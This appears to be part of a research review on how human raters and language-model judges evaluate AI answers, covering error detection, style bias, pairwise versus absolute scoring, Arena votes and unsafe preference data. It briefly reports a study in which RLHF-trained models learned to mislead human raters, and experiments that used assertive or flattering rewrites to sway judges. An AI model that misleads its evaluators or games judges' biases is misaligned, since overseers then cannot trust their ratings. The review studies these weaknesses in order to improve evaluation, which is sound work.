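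The table and the rules were on the screen throughout, so participants had the evidence they needed, but to catch the last kind of error they also had to understand that evidence. A lack of knowledge also caused false alarms. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect. Starting with three wrong figures in a row, which might have made people more alert, also had no clear effect. Participants who spent longer on the task caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

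When people had to supply the right figure each time they rejected one, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have shifted their criterion without improving their sensitivity. Marking errors also takes extra work for each error, so raters may not record every error they notice.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. Their higher accuracy may reflect strictness rather than a better ability to tell wrong figures from correct ones, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, which favours strict raters.

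Experts also miss planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct assessments, which implies a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51% of false positives, where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of false negatives, where it missed something that was there. This fits the earlier expectation that omissions are hard to see when nothing on the page points to them.

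After seeing the AI's assessments of the videos, the experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. The researchers conclude that people often recognise a bad AI output without acting on it. But an expert whose rating was already sound had no reason to change it when the AI was wrong, so a low revision rate is partly desirable.

### Expertise and time

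Experts' advantage depends on whether their expertise covers the error. Wu and Aji's raters with master's degrees were good at rejecting absurd advice but not single wrong numbers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, used reviewers with directly relevant skills and gave them far more time. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors from the same pool, who had typically used the programming language for five years, then reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

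The reviewers still caught substantially fewer of the bugs than language models did, including CriticGPT, which the researchers had trained for the task. McAleese and colleagues give three reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote short reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to find. The contractors who inserted the bugs tried to make them difficult, so reviewers would presumably catch more of the errors that models make naturally. But the reviewers' 50 minutes was many times longer than raters had in the other experiments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave raters only three to ten minutes, and found that the raters approved more wrong answers after developers had trained the model on human feedback.

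### Machine critiques and evidence

A list of possible errors can direct a rater's attention to flaws that an ordinary reading would miss. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) used a language model to suggest further errors in summaries whose factual errors people had already marked. People then accepted or rejected each suggestion. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so the original annotators had found at most 76% of them. Of 500 summaries that the annotators had passed as consistent with their sources, 128 had errors. However, the reviewers couldn't decide whether some of the suggested errors were real.

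McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT training data, most of it unrelated to code. They applied their critic model to answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they rated only 6% that poorly.

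The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the critic had flagged the answers as suspicious. Those answers would probably have fared worse on a second reading even if nobody had seen the critique. The gap therefore combines the benefit of choosing which answers to recheck with the benefit of showing raters where to look, and only the second improves the raters' own detection of errors.

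Critiques also contain false alarms, and models that caught more bugs tended to invent more. People working with CriticGPT wrote much more complete reviews than people working alone. They reported fewer imaginary or trivial bugs than the model did by itself, but did not find more real problems. They mostly removed the model's bad suggestions and seldom added bugs they had found themselves.

Raters' judgments also depend on what they see beside the answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual workers, using their own online research, judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% correctly.

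The AI had low confidence in its verdicts on 280 of the sentences. On those, people voting without help were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers therefore used human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, which brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had gathered. Since people judged only the 280 sentences, this implies that the evidence helped them get roughly 85% of those right.

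Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation was less effective than showing them quotations, because they relied on the AI even when it was wrong. Quotations left the judgement to them. For paracetamol answer B, the rater would see the NHS sentence about eight tablets instead of a message that an AI considers the answer accurate. Citations inside the answer are a poor substitute because, according to *Plausibility as Failure*, they can mask factual errors. A reader may see a reference and assume that somebody has checked it.

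As the raters gained practice, quotations and search results stopped improving their accuracy, and the AI's verdicts and explanations began to reduce it. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as raters improve, so a team that tests an aid on new raters would need to test it again on the same people later.

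## Experiments with language models as judges

A language model can judge the same pair of answers in several formats, or judge it again after one answer is restyled, with no memory of its earlier verdicts. Tripathi and colleagues used this to measure how much style alone affects choices and scores.

### Assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites

The researchers started with MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots, and recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, with instructions to keep its factual claims, including the wrong ones. In one example, a chatbot had answered that 15 people boarded a bus, when the correct number was 38. The assertive version called 15 "indisputable".

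The researchers counted a flip when the judge switched to preferring the rewritten answer. Pairwise choices flipped in about 35% of cases, while absolute scores, given to one answer at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, flipped in about 9%. The three styles were about equally effective.

A second test used 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a set number of paragraphs or a required keyword. Both answers in a pair obeyed all three rules and differed only in style. The judges had instructions to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

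| Judge (size in billions of parameters) | Choices flipped | Scores flipped | Equal pairs: choices tied | Equal pairs: scores tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (3) | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

Tripathi and colleagues measured how far the judges moved from their first verdicts, not whether either verdict was right, so a flip is not necessarily a mistake. Any rewording would probably have flipped a few verdicts. The ties are clearer evidence because the researchers knew the correct verdict in those cases, and the judges choosing between answers almost never gave it.

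In a third test, one answer followed all three rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. When both answers had the same tone, the two larger judges usually ranked the faultless answer first in both formats, especially when the other answer broke more rules. When the faulty answer was also assertive, pairwise choices became much less accurate, mainly when it broke one or two rules, while absolute scores stayed about as accurate as before.

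The wording changed more than intended. One prompt asked for a camera advertisement, and the assertive answer that broke one rule began "Unleash your creativity with our groundbreaking portable camera!" It was a different advertisement from the plain version, and arguably a better one. Choosing it was understandable but still an error, because the judges had been told to look only at the format.

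### Robust scores or coarse ones

Scores may flip less often because judges ignore style when grading, or because scores are too coarse to show small differences of any kind. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is worth 5.1 points and assertive wording raises it to 5.3. Both versions get a 5 if scores are rounded to whole numbers. A judge who has to choose between them will pick the assertive version, although the bias is the same in both formats. Reversing a verdict based on scores is harder still, because an answer that trails by one point has to gain two to win.

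Tripathi and colleagues calculated scores from the probability that the judge gave to each number from 1 to 7. This could have produced fine distinctions, but the scores must have been coarse in practice, because they were identical in 85% to 93% of equal pairs. The researchers also ranked the six chatbots by each format and made the answers of the three lowest more assertive. Those chatbots climbed sharply when judges chose between answers and moved less when judges scored them. But the scores had put GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the bottom three. Unless that is a misprint, the ranking based on scores was stable but not very good.

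The third test is evidence against coarseness as the only explanation, because the scores did reflect broken rules. However, only one answer in each pair was flawed, and its flaw was a countable breach of a rule. A scale could distinguish an answer that follows three rules from one that follows two, yet still give the same score to two answers with different factual errors.

Coarse scores can hide differences that a judge can see. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a judge score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the reference labels, but picking the top-scoring answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers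 to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the scores tied in 67% of comparisons.

The judge recovered 61.2% of the possible gain when it chose directly between two answers, compared with 21.1% for scores on matched pairs. Tied scores alone could explain much of that gap. If 67% of pairs tie and are decided by coin toss, and those pairs differ in quality as much as the rest, even perfect scores on the remaining pairs would recover only a third of the gain.

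Pairwise comparison can also miss differences in quality if the judge is allowed to declare a tie. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared passages by their relevance to a search query. They seldom preferred the less relevant passage, but they declared more ties as the gap in relevance narrowed. Their confidence did not indicate when they were wrong. One judge, Gemma, had an average confidence of 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

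*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides a better test of whether coarseness explains the robustness of scores. The study used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but does not follow it, and 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench. It used probability-weighted scores for both sets, which make exact ties unlikely. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label.

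| Judge | Adversarial pairs: choices | Adversarial pairs: scores | Ordinary pairs: choices | Ordinary pairs: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 52% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 78% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 83% | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 94% | 90% |

Even with fine-grained scores, every judge was more accurate on the adversarial pairs when scoring answers and on the ordinary pairs when choosing between them. So ties do not fully explain why judges are less easily misled by an attractive but faulty answer when scoring, or why they do better on ordinary pairs when choosing.

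The advantage of absolute scores over pairwise comparison on adversarial pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 points, or six pairs, for the strongest. All four models are now well out of date, and a current judge might show no difference. But Tripathi and colleagues found that larger judges flipped about as often as smaller ones, so greater ability may not remove the effect of style in every task.

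### When every answer is wrong

Tests of language models as judges nearly always include an acceptable answer. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, however, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) had three models answer each question ten times, discarded the correct answers, and asked the same models which of two wrong answers was less wrong.

To check the verdicts, they needed a measure of wrongness for each of four tasks. One task was to find the shortest path through a network. If the shortest path has length 5, a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. The exact measure is:

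1 − (length of the answer − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

If the longest possible path without repeated points is 17, the path of length 8 scores 0.75 and the path of length 11 scores 0.5. For puzzles with three blanks, the measure was the share of blanks filled correctly. For biographies, it was the share of individual claims that Wikipedia passages supported. For commonsense questions, it was another model's estimate of how plausible the answer was, which is the least reliable of the four measures.

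None of these measures accounts for how harmful an error is. A biography with one libellous falsehood and nine true claims would count as less wrong than one with two incorrect dates and eight true claims.

The judges either chose between two answers or scored answers from 0 to 5. Yao and colleagues kept a choice only if the judge made it again with the answers in the opposite order, and they kept scores only for the pairs whose scores differed most.

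| Judge | All choices | Choices that survived a change of order | All scores | Scores, widest half of gaps | Scores, widest tenth of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 40.0% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.4% | 53.6% | 33.5% | 54.7% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | 62.4% | 39.3% | 64.1% | 70.9% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that scoring works best, but they compare results from filters that keep different shares of the pairs. GPT-4o's 70.9% for scoring covers only the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps, while its 62.4% for pairwise comparison covers the roughly 60% of choices that stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. For the half of pairs with the widest gaps, scoring reaches 64.1%, which is close to the result for pairwise comparison.

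Unfiltered scores look worse than chance only because the researchers counted ties as mistakes. GPT-4o's scores gave the correct verdict on 39% of all pairs. The half of the pairs with the widest score gaps accounted for 32 of those 39 percentage points, and the other half accounted for 7. Guessing would have added 25 points in that second half, so most of its pairs must have been ties. If a coin toss settled the ties, GPT-4o's scores would be right roughly 57% to 59% of the time, about the same as its 56% when choosing between two answers directly.

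The judge also had context for its scores because it saw five answers to a question in one prompt. This report classes that as side-by-side presentation with a score for each answer. In a smaller test on the puzzles and paths, GPT-4o also scored the answers one at a time. For the widest half of gaps, its accuracy was 62.0% when it saw one answer at a time and 66.9% when it saw five. Choices that stayed the same when the answers were reordered averaged 64.7% on the same two tasks. For the widest tenth of gaps, scoring accuracy was similar with one answer (71.0%) and with five (72.3%).

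On harder problems, including chess puzzles, the result reversed and pairwise comparison did slightly better. GPT-4o was right in 56.8% of the pairwise choices that remained after filtering, and in 54.1% of the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps. The experiment gives little reason to prefer either format for wrong answers, but it does show that these judges could hardly rank wrong answers unless they were allowed to skip most of the difficult pairs.

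The three-blank puzzles help to explain when the failures occurred, because Yao and colleagues put the correct answers back for this analysis. The figures below use only the widest half of the gaps between GPT-4o's scores. The answers in each row differ by one blank.

| Better answer | Worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 3 blanks right | 2 right | 72% |
| 2 right | 1 right | 76% |
| 1 right | None right | 51% |

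When flawed answers were partly right, GPT-4o was no worse at ranking two of them than at telling a flawless answer from a slightly flawed one. It did no better than chance when one answer was almost entirely wrong and the other entirely wrong. Difficulty comparing bad answers may therefore be less of a problem for two paracetamol answers with one mistake each than for two answers that are mostly invented.

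GPT-4o was also worse at judging its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. On the biographies, its accuracy for the widest tenth of gaps was 80% for Llama's answers and 59% for its own. If a model writes a false date because it believes the date is correct, it has no reason to object to that date when judging. GPT-4o's wrong answers also come from questions that were too hard for it, whereas it could have answered some of the questions that Llama got wrong.

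### What a change of order cannot catch

Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so asking twice is now a common precaution. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, sets out what it should achieve. If a judge errs with probability ε each time, independently, then:

P(both verdicts right) = (1 − ε)²

P(verdicts conflict) = 2ε(1 − ε)

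P(both verdicts wrong) = ε²

With an error rate of 20%, the two verdicts conflict in 32% of pairs, and 94% of the verdicts that agree are right.

When both answers are wrong, a judge's errors in the two orders are not independent. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's verdicts conflicted in about 40% of pairs when the order was swapped. If its errors were independent, this would imply an error rate of 28%, and the choices that stayed the same in both orders should have been right 87% of the time. They were right 62% of the time. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have been systematic rather than random, as when a judge misses an overdose in one answer regardless of the order.

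Li estimated the error rates of six newer models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on texts such as slogans, poems and academic abstracts. The rates were similar whether the better text came first or second, and Claude did best overall. The method needs no correct answers because it estimates errors from inconsistencies in the verdicts. This keeps its cost low, but a judge that always preferred the more fluent text would be perfectly consistent and so appear to make no errors.

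### Agreement with human judgement

The main argument for pairwise model judges is how well they agree with people. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *LLM Comparative Assessment*, asked small and medium-sized models to judge summaries, dialogue and other texts. When FlanT5, a model with 3 billion parameters, judged the coherence of news summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.15 with human grades, while a ranking from its pairwise choices had a correlation of 0.51. Pairwise choices also matched human grades better than plain scores did for most other models and qualities.

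Pairwise choices had the advantage of more judgments. Each article had 16 summaries, and the judge compared every pair in both orders, making 240 comparisons against 16 scores. Better scoring also closed some of the gap. With detailed instructions and probability-weighted scores, the largest Llama 2 model tested reached 0.53 for coherence, compared with 0.41 for choices, though choices still did better in most cases. Some models were biased towards one position and picked it about 80% of the time.

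The difference was smaller with GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger judge. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) sorted texts by repeated comparisons, and for most qualities the resulting order matched human grades better than scoring did. The correlation for coherence rose from 0.44 to 0.53 on one set of news summaries and from 0.35 to 0.44 on stories.

The exception was consistency, or whether a summary's facts agree with the article. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well in both formats (0.46 for scores and 0.47 for choices), while GPT-3.5 and Mistral did better with scores. Liu and colleagues think this is because people had given 86.7% of the summaries full marks, which left little to compare. That is plausible, but hidden flaws matter most for consistency, so the general advantage of choices may not extend to hidden flaws.

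Agreement with human graders is an imperfect test of a model judge when both answers contain flaws. The error studies found that human graders often miss false statements in confident prose. A model judge that misses the same statements will agree with the graders, so it will appear more accurate than a judge that catches them.

### Reasoning about each answer alone

A judge may also identify a flaw and choose the faulty answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing. They then read its explanations for 100 wrong choices. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it chose.

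This suggests that the judge detected the flaw but weighed it wrongly, although a judge that has to list weaknesses for both answers will name the real one fairly often anyway. Some of the labels are also debatable. One task was to write a witty headline about a study linking spinach with intelligence. The judge preferred "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", and many readers might agree, but the label favoured the other headline.

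In Jeong and colleagues' PrePair method, the judge analyses each answer in a separate prompt, without seeing the other, and then reads both analyses and chooses. On the adversarial pairs, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 54%. Its accuracy was only 38% when it wrote two analyses in the same layout with both answers in view, so the improvement came from reading the answers separately. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at about 86%. On the ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, PrePair made two of the four judges about 3 points less accurate and left the other two almost unchanged.

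Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit from PrePair in *REIFE*, a larger test that tried 15 ways of asking for a choice on 25 models and four sets of pairs. PrePair had the best average accuracy, at 67.9% against 66.2% for a plain choice. It gained 8 points on the adversarial pairs but lost 2 on summaries written to detailed instructions. When the researchers matched each method with the model that suited it best on each set of pairs, PrePair came seventh, so it mainly helps weaker judges.

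For the paracetamol pair, reading the answers separately would stop B's smooth prose from making A's spelling look worse. But the judge would also analyse B without access to the "8" in answer A, which is the best clue that twelve tablets might be wrong. A judge without knowledge of the limit could still detect the conflict at the final step, when it receives both analyses, if they mention the doses.

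### Rubrics and reference answers

Pairwise comparison can also use rubrics. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes pairwise prompts that include a high-quality reference answer or a rubric with criteria such as factual accuracy and clarity. Several of the methods in *REIFE* use prompts of this kind. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over the 25 models.

| What the judge had or did before choosing | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs | Average of all four sets |
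|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 74.7% | 53.5% | 66.2% |
| Wrote its own criteria for the question | 75.8% | 56.2% | 67.1% |
| Wrote its own criteria and a reference answer | 76.6% | 58.3% | 67.6% |
| Received a reference answer from GPT-4o | 76.7% | 58.0% | 67.7% |
| Compared the answers on one general quality at a time | 77.1% | 42.3% | 63.6% |

Giving the judges criteria written for the particular question helped a little, and giving them a reference answer helped slightly more. Having them consider general qualities such as accuracy and fluency made them slightly better on ordinary pairs and much worse on adversarial ones. An answer designed to look good will win on several general qualities even if it doesn't do what the user asked. Paracetamol answer B, for example, would win on clarity, tone and grammar and lose only on the dose.

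Writing its own criteria does not give a judge model information it lacks. If the model wrongly puts the limit at twelve tablets, it may write a rubric that requires twelve. An outside reference avoids this problem if the reference is correct and the judge applies it. The judge in the Polish legal test did not apply its reference.

The strongest models judged most accurately when they wrote their own criteria and also used a reference. When the researchers picked the most accurate model for each of the four sets, accuracy averaged 86.9% with this method and 84.8% when the model simply chose the better answer. The extra instructions therefore added about 2 points, and most of a good judge's accuracy came from the model.

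Using several judges is an obvious safeguard for rubric scores given to single texts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether judges make different mistakes, using cheaper, faster "decision models" alongside ordinary language models. One decision model made 84 errors with high confidence, and in 73 of those cases the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer.

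Some of those 84 may be mistakes in the human labels, since four judges agreeing against a label is a reason to check it. If most are real errors by the judges, a panel gives little protection against them. The panel of three also did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset, and it was significantly worse on two. Agreement among model judges is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because they may all overlook the same false claim, as human examiners can.

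The format in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) allows a judge to reject both answers. In one set of prompts, the judge is shown two responses and asked which is better. Separate questions cover whether each response is correct and of high quality. The instructions put correctness first and rule out rewarding length, formatting or a confident tone by themselves. If both paracetamol answers recommended twelve tablets, a judge that had learned the dose limit could prefer one and still mark both as incorrect.

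## Flawed pairs in real training data and leaderboards, and their effect on models

Visitors to Arena, the public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, type a question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.0% of the time and a tie 18.7% of the time.

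The share depended on the models and the question. The figures below cover the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

| Votes | "Both are bad" |
|---|---|
| Strongest third of model pairs | 14.5% |
| Middle third | 16.3% |
| Weakest third | 20.4% |
| All English questions | 17.2% |
| Easy English questions, one message long | 14.7% |

Voters rejected both answers in about one vote in seven, even for the strongest pairs. The true share of flawed pairs must be higher, because voters who dislike both answers can still pick the better one, and they don't reject answers for errors they miss.

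### How a ranking counts a rejection

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's ranking counts a tie as half a win for each model. Chen and colleagues treat "both are bad" votes the same way when they calculate ratings. Suppose a model rated 1100 meets one rated 900, and the voter judges both answers bad. Under the Elo formula, the stronger model's expected score is 76%, so half a win lowers its rating. If each vote can move a rating by up to 10 points, the stronger model loses 2.6 points and the weaker one gains 2.6, despite its bad answer.

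Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, keep the rejection as a separate result. They imagine a third, "bad" model whose score is fixed at zero. If φ is the exponential of a model's score and λ reflects how readily voters declare ties, then:

P(A wins) = φA / (φA + λφB + 1)

P(both are bad) = 1 / (1 + φA + φB)

Ordinary ties take up the remaining probability. The second formula is the same as Rho and Lee's option to reject every answer. The table applies the model, with λ set to 2, to the two pairs used earlier to illustrate that option.

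| Scores of A and B | A wins | B wins | Ordinary tie | Both are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 53% | 15% | 23% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 22% | 7% | 4% | 67% |

Suppose a ranking counts both ties and rejections as half wins. A's overall score is then 69% in the first pair and 58% in the second, although A leads by one point in both. Pooling the two kinds of vote hides that the second pair is bad and makes two bad models look closer together than they are.

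Frick and colleagues trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to predict a separate set of model scores for each question. When an extra term is added, a low score can mean that a model answers that kind of question badly, regardless of which model it is compared with.

### Voters became harder to please

A score anchored to "bad" shifts when voters' idea of what is bad shifts. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The overall share rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024 because the models on the site improved so much over that period.

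Harder questions could produce the same trend, but the trend barely changed when the researchers controlled for language, subject and difficulty. It also appeared among returning voters, at 1.90 points a month. However, the log identifies voters only by network address and contains no text, so nobody could check whether people were asking the same questions.

From January to August 2024, rejections rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is an advantage of comparison for ranking models across several months, but a reason for caution when judging whether they are good enough.

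In signal detection terms, voters may have become stricter or better at finding flaws. The stronger model's share stayed flat, which fits strictness slightly better, since voters who were better at finding flaws should also have picked the stronger model more often. Chen and colleagues say their data can't separate the two explanations and suggest using answers with known flaws to do so. For leaderboards, they propose keeping some unchanged models in circulation and subtracting the monthly drift in those models' rejections from that of the other models. When they tried this, the average trend for 18 models fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. They also recommend asking voters for a forced choice and a separate verdict on whether each answer is acceptable.

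### What a draw means

Most research on Arena's draws does not distinguish pairs of good answers from pairs of bad ones. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* reports that draws make up 30 to 40% of votes in three collections, close to the combined share of ordinary ties and rejections in Chen and colleagues' data. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the questions that a language model rated easiest and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Chen and colleagues found fewer rejections on easy questions, so the extra draws there were probably ordinary ties between two sound answers. On hard questions, rejections may take the place of these ties, which would explain why the total number of draws changed little across difficulty levels above the easiest.

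The same study found that draws were almost as common between models with very different ratings as between closely matched ones, whereas *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found more ties between closely matched models. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* averages at least 200 decisive votes for each pair of models, so differences between questions mostly cancel out. The other study looks at single votes, which depend heavily on the question, so closeness can be a poor predictor of any one draw even if it affects a pair's long-run tie rate.

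Bakshi and colleagues found that votes also depend on how alike the two models are. Voters declared some kind of draw in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When voters did pick a winner between related models, their choices were more lopsided than the models' ratings predicted. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Related models write alike, and voters seem to base their choice on the few details that differ.

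Reward-model training data often pair two answers from the same model, which are likely to share errors. A choice between the two answers can't record a shared error, so such errors may be most common in the data that developers use most. Bakshi and colleagues did not test reward models and only hypothesize that their result extends to them.

### Preferred answers that are still unsafe

Safety data contain many more bad pairs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o mini to check both answers in two large collections of choices: PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, and HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness and was released by the AI company Anthropic. The second and third columns below are calculated from the published shares.

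| Collection | Preferred answer unsafe | Both answers unsafe | Preferred safe, rejected unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (43,452 pairs) | 82.2% | about 82% | 16.0% |
| HH-RLHF (49,388 pairs) | 6.6% | about 5% | 8.0% |

In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, the "preferred" answer was the less harmful of two harmful ones, while in HH-RLHF it was usually the better of two safe ones. A developer who looked only at the choices could not tell which kind of pair they came from. A single model judged the answers, and a stricter or more lenient judge would give different figures, but the gap between the datasets is too wide to be explained by the judge's strictness.

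*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* warns that training directly on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs would teach a model to comply with harmful requests. It therefore kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. This filter removes the problem but also discards all the raters' judgments about degrees of harm.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset designed to account for pairs in which both answers are bad. Alongside raters' choices between answers, it has safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, covering 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Part of the data has separate choices for helpfulness and harmlessness. If both answers explain how to commit a crime, the labels show it, whichever answer the rater preferred. A developer loses this information only by training on the choices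 and ignoring the labels.

The instructions in *BeaverTails* (2023), a related collection, require raters to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. This prevents a charming unsafe answer from ranking above a dull safe one, but if all the answers are unsafe, one of them still comes first, so ranking rules can't replace labels. For answers of similar safety, the instructions favour objective evidence, a neutral stance and less ambiguous wording. These are sensible qualities, but unsafe advice such as "a maximum of twelve in 24 hours" can also be unambiguous.

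Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately seems to make the task easier. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but an overall preference forces each rater to decide privately how much harm to accept from a useful answer. *Llama 2* (2023) used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and some unsafe answers scored low for safety but high for helpfulness, a difference that a single score would hide.

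| Design | What it records about two bad answers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Arena vote | That the voter rejected both | What was wrong, and which was worse |
| Ranking with half wins | A draw | That the voter rejected both |
| Choice with "equal" votes removed | Which was less bad, if the rater had a preference | Every pair the rater called equal |
| *BeaverTails* ranking | Which was less harmful | Whether the better one was safe, unless a label is used too |
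| PKU-SafeRLHF choices and labels | Which was preferred, and how harmful each was | Flaws outside the 19 categories, and flaws the rater missed |

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on pairwise choices made by a language model, GPT-3.5, which judged each pair in both orders. They removed the pairs rated equal, including those they recorded as "equal" because GPT-3.5's choice changed with the order. Two poor answers that produced inconsistent choices would therefore be missing from the training data. Their other reward model learned from grades, rescaled from 1–7 to 0–1, so two answers graded 2 would both have taught it to give low scores.

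On medical questions, a model can also have a high preference score and still fail often on safety and accuracy. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares pairwise preferences with rubric scores for harmlessness and accuracy, counting a score of −1 or −2 as a failure. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, failed about 18% of the time on each criterion, while DeepSeek-Chat failed 3 to 5% of the time. GPT-OSS nevertheless had the higher preference score (0.82 against 0.41), which implies winning about 60% of direct comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. The paper cautions against using these figures to rank the models, because the evaluation conditions differed.

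### Training on wrong answers only

Pairs in which both answers are wrong can still be useful for training. Yao and colleagues asked models which of two wrong answers was less wrong, then used the judgments to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Each training run used 4,000 pairs and no correct answers. Some runs used only Llama's own wrong answers, and others also included some from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

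They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model from pairs without building a reward model first. If π is the probability the model gives to an answer and π₀ the probability it gave before training, the quantity to be minimised is:

−log σ( β [ log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β controls how strongly the model is held to its starting point. The expression gets smaller as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and no term in it depends on whether either answer is correct.

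The table shows the average improvement, in percentage points, across the four tasks described earlier, calculated from the published results for each task. "Less wrong" is the rise in the quality measure among answers that were still wrong after training.

| Source of the preferences | Llama's answers: less wrong | Llama's answers: more correct | Three models' answers: less wrong | Three models' answers: more correct |
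|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's choices, if unchanged when reordered | 5.4 | 4.1 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o's scores, widest half of gaps | 6.4 | 2.8 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o's scores, widest tenth of gaps | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| The true quality measure | 8.5 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Yao and colleagues highlight that answers were up to 9.0% less wrong and up to 7.0% more often correct. These are the best figures from eight runs, each from a different run. The averages over all eight were 7.4 and 4.5 points. Each task had only about 40 to 60 test questions.

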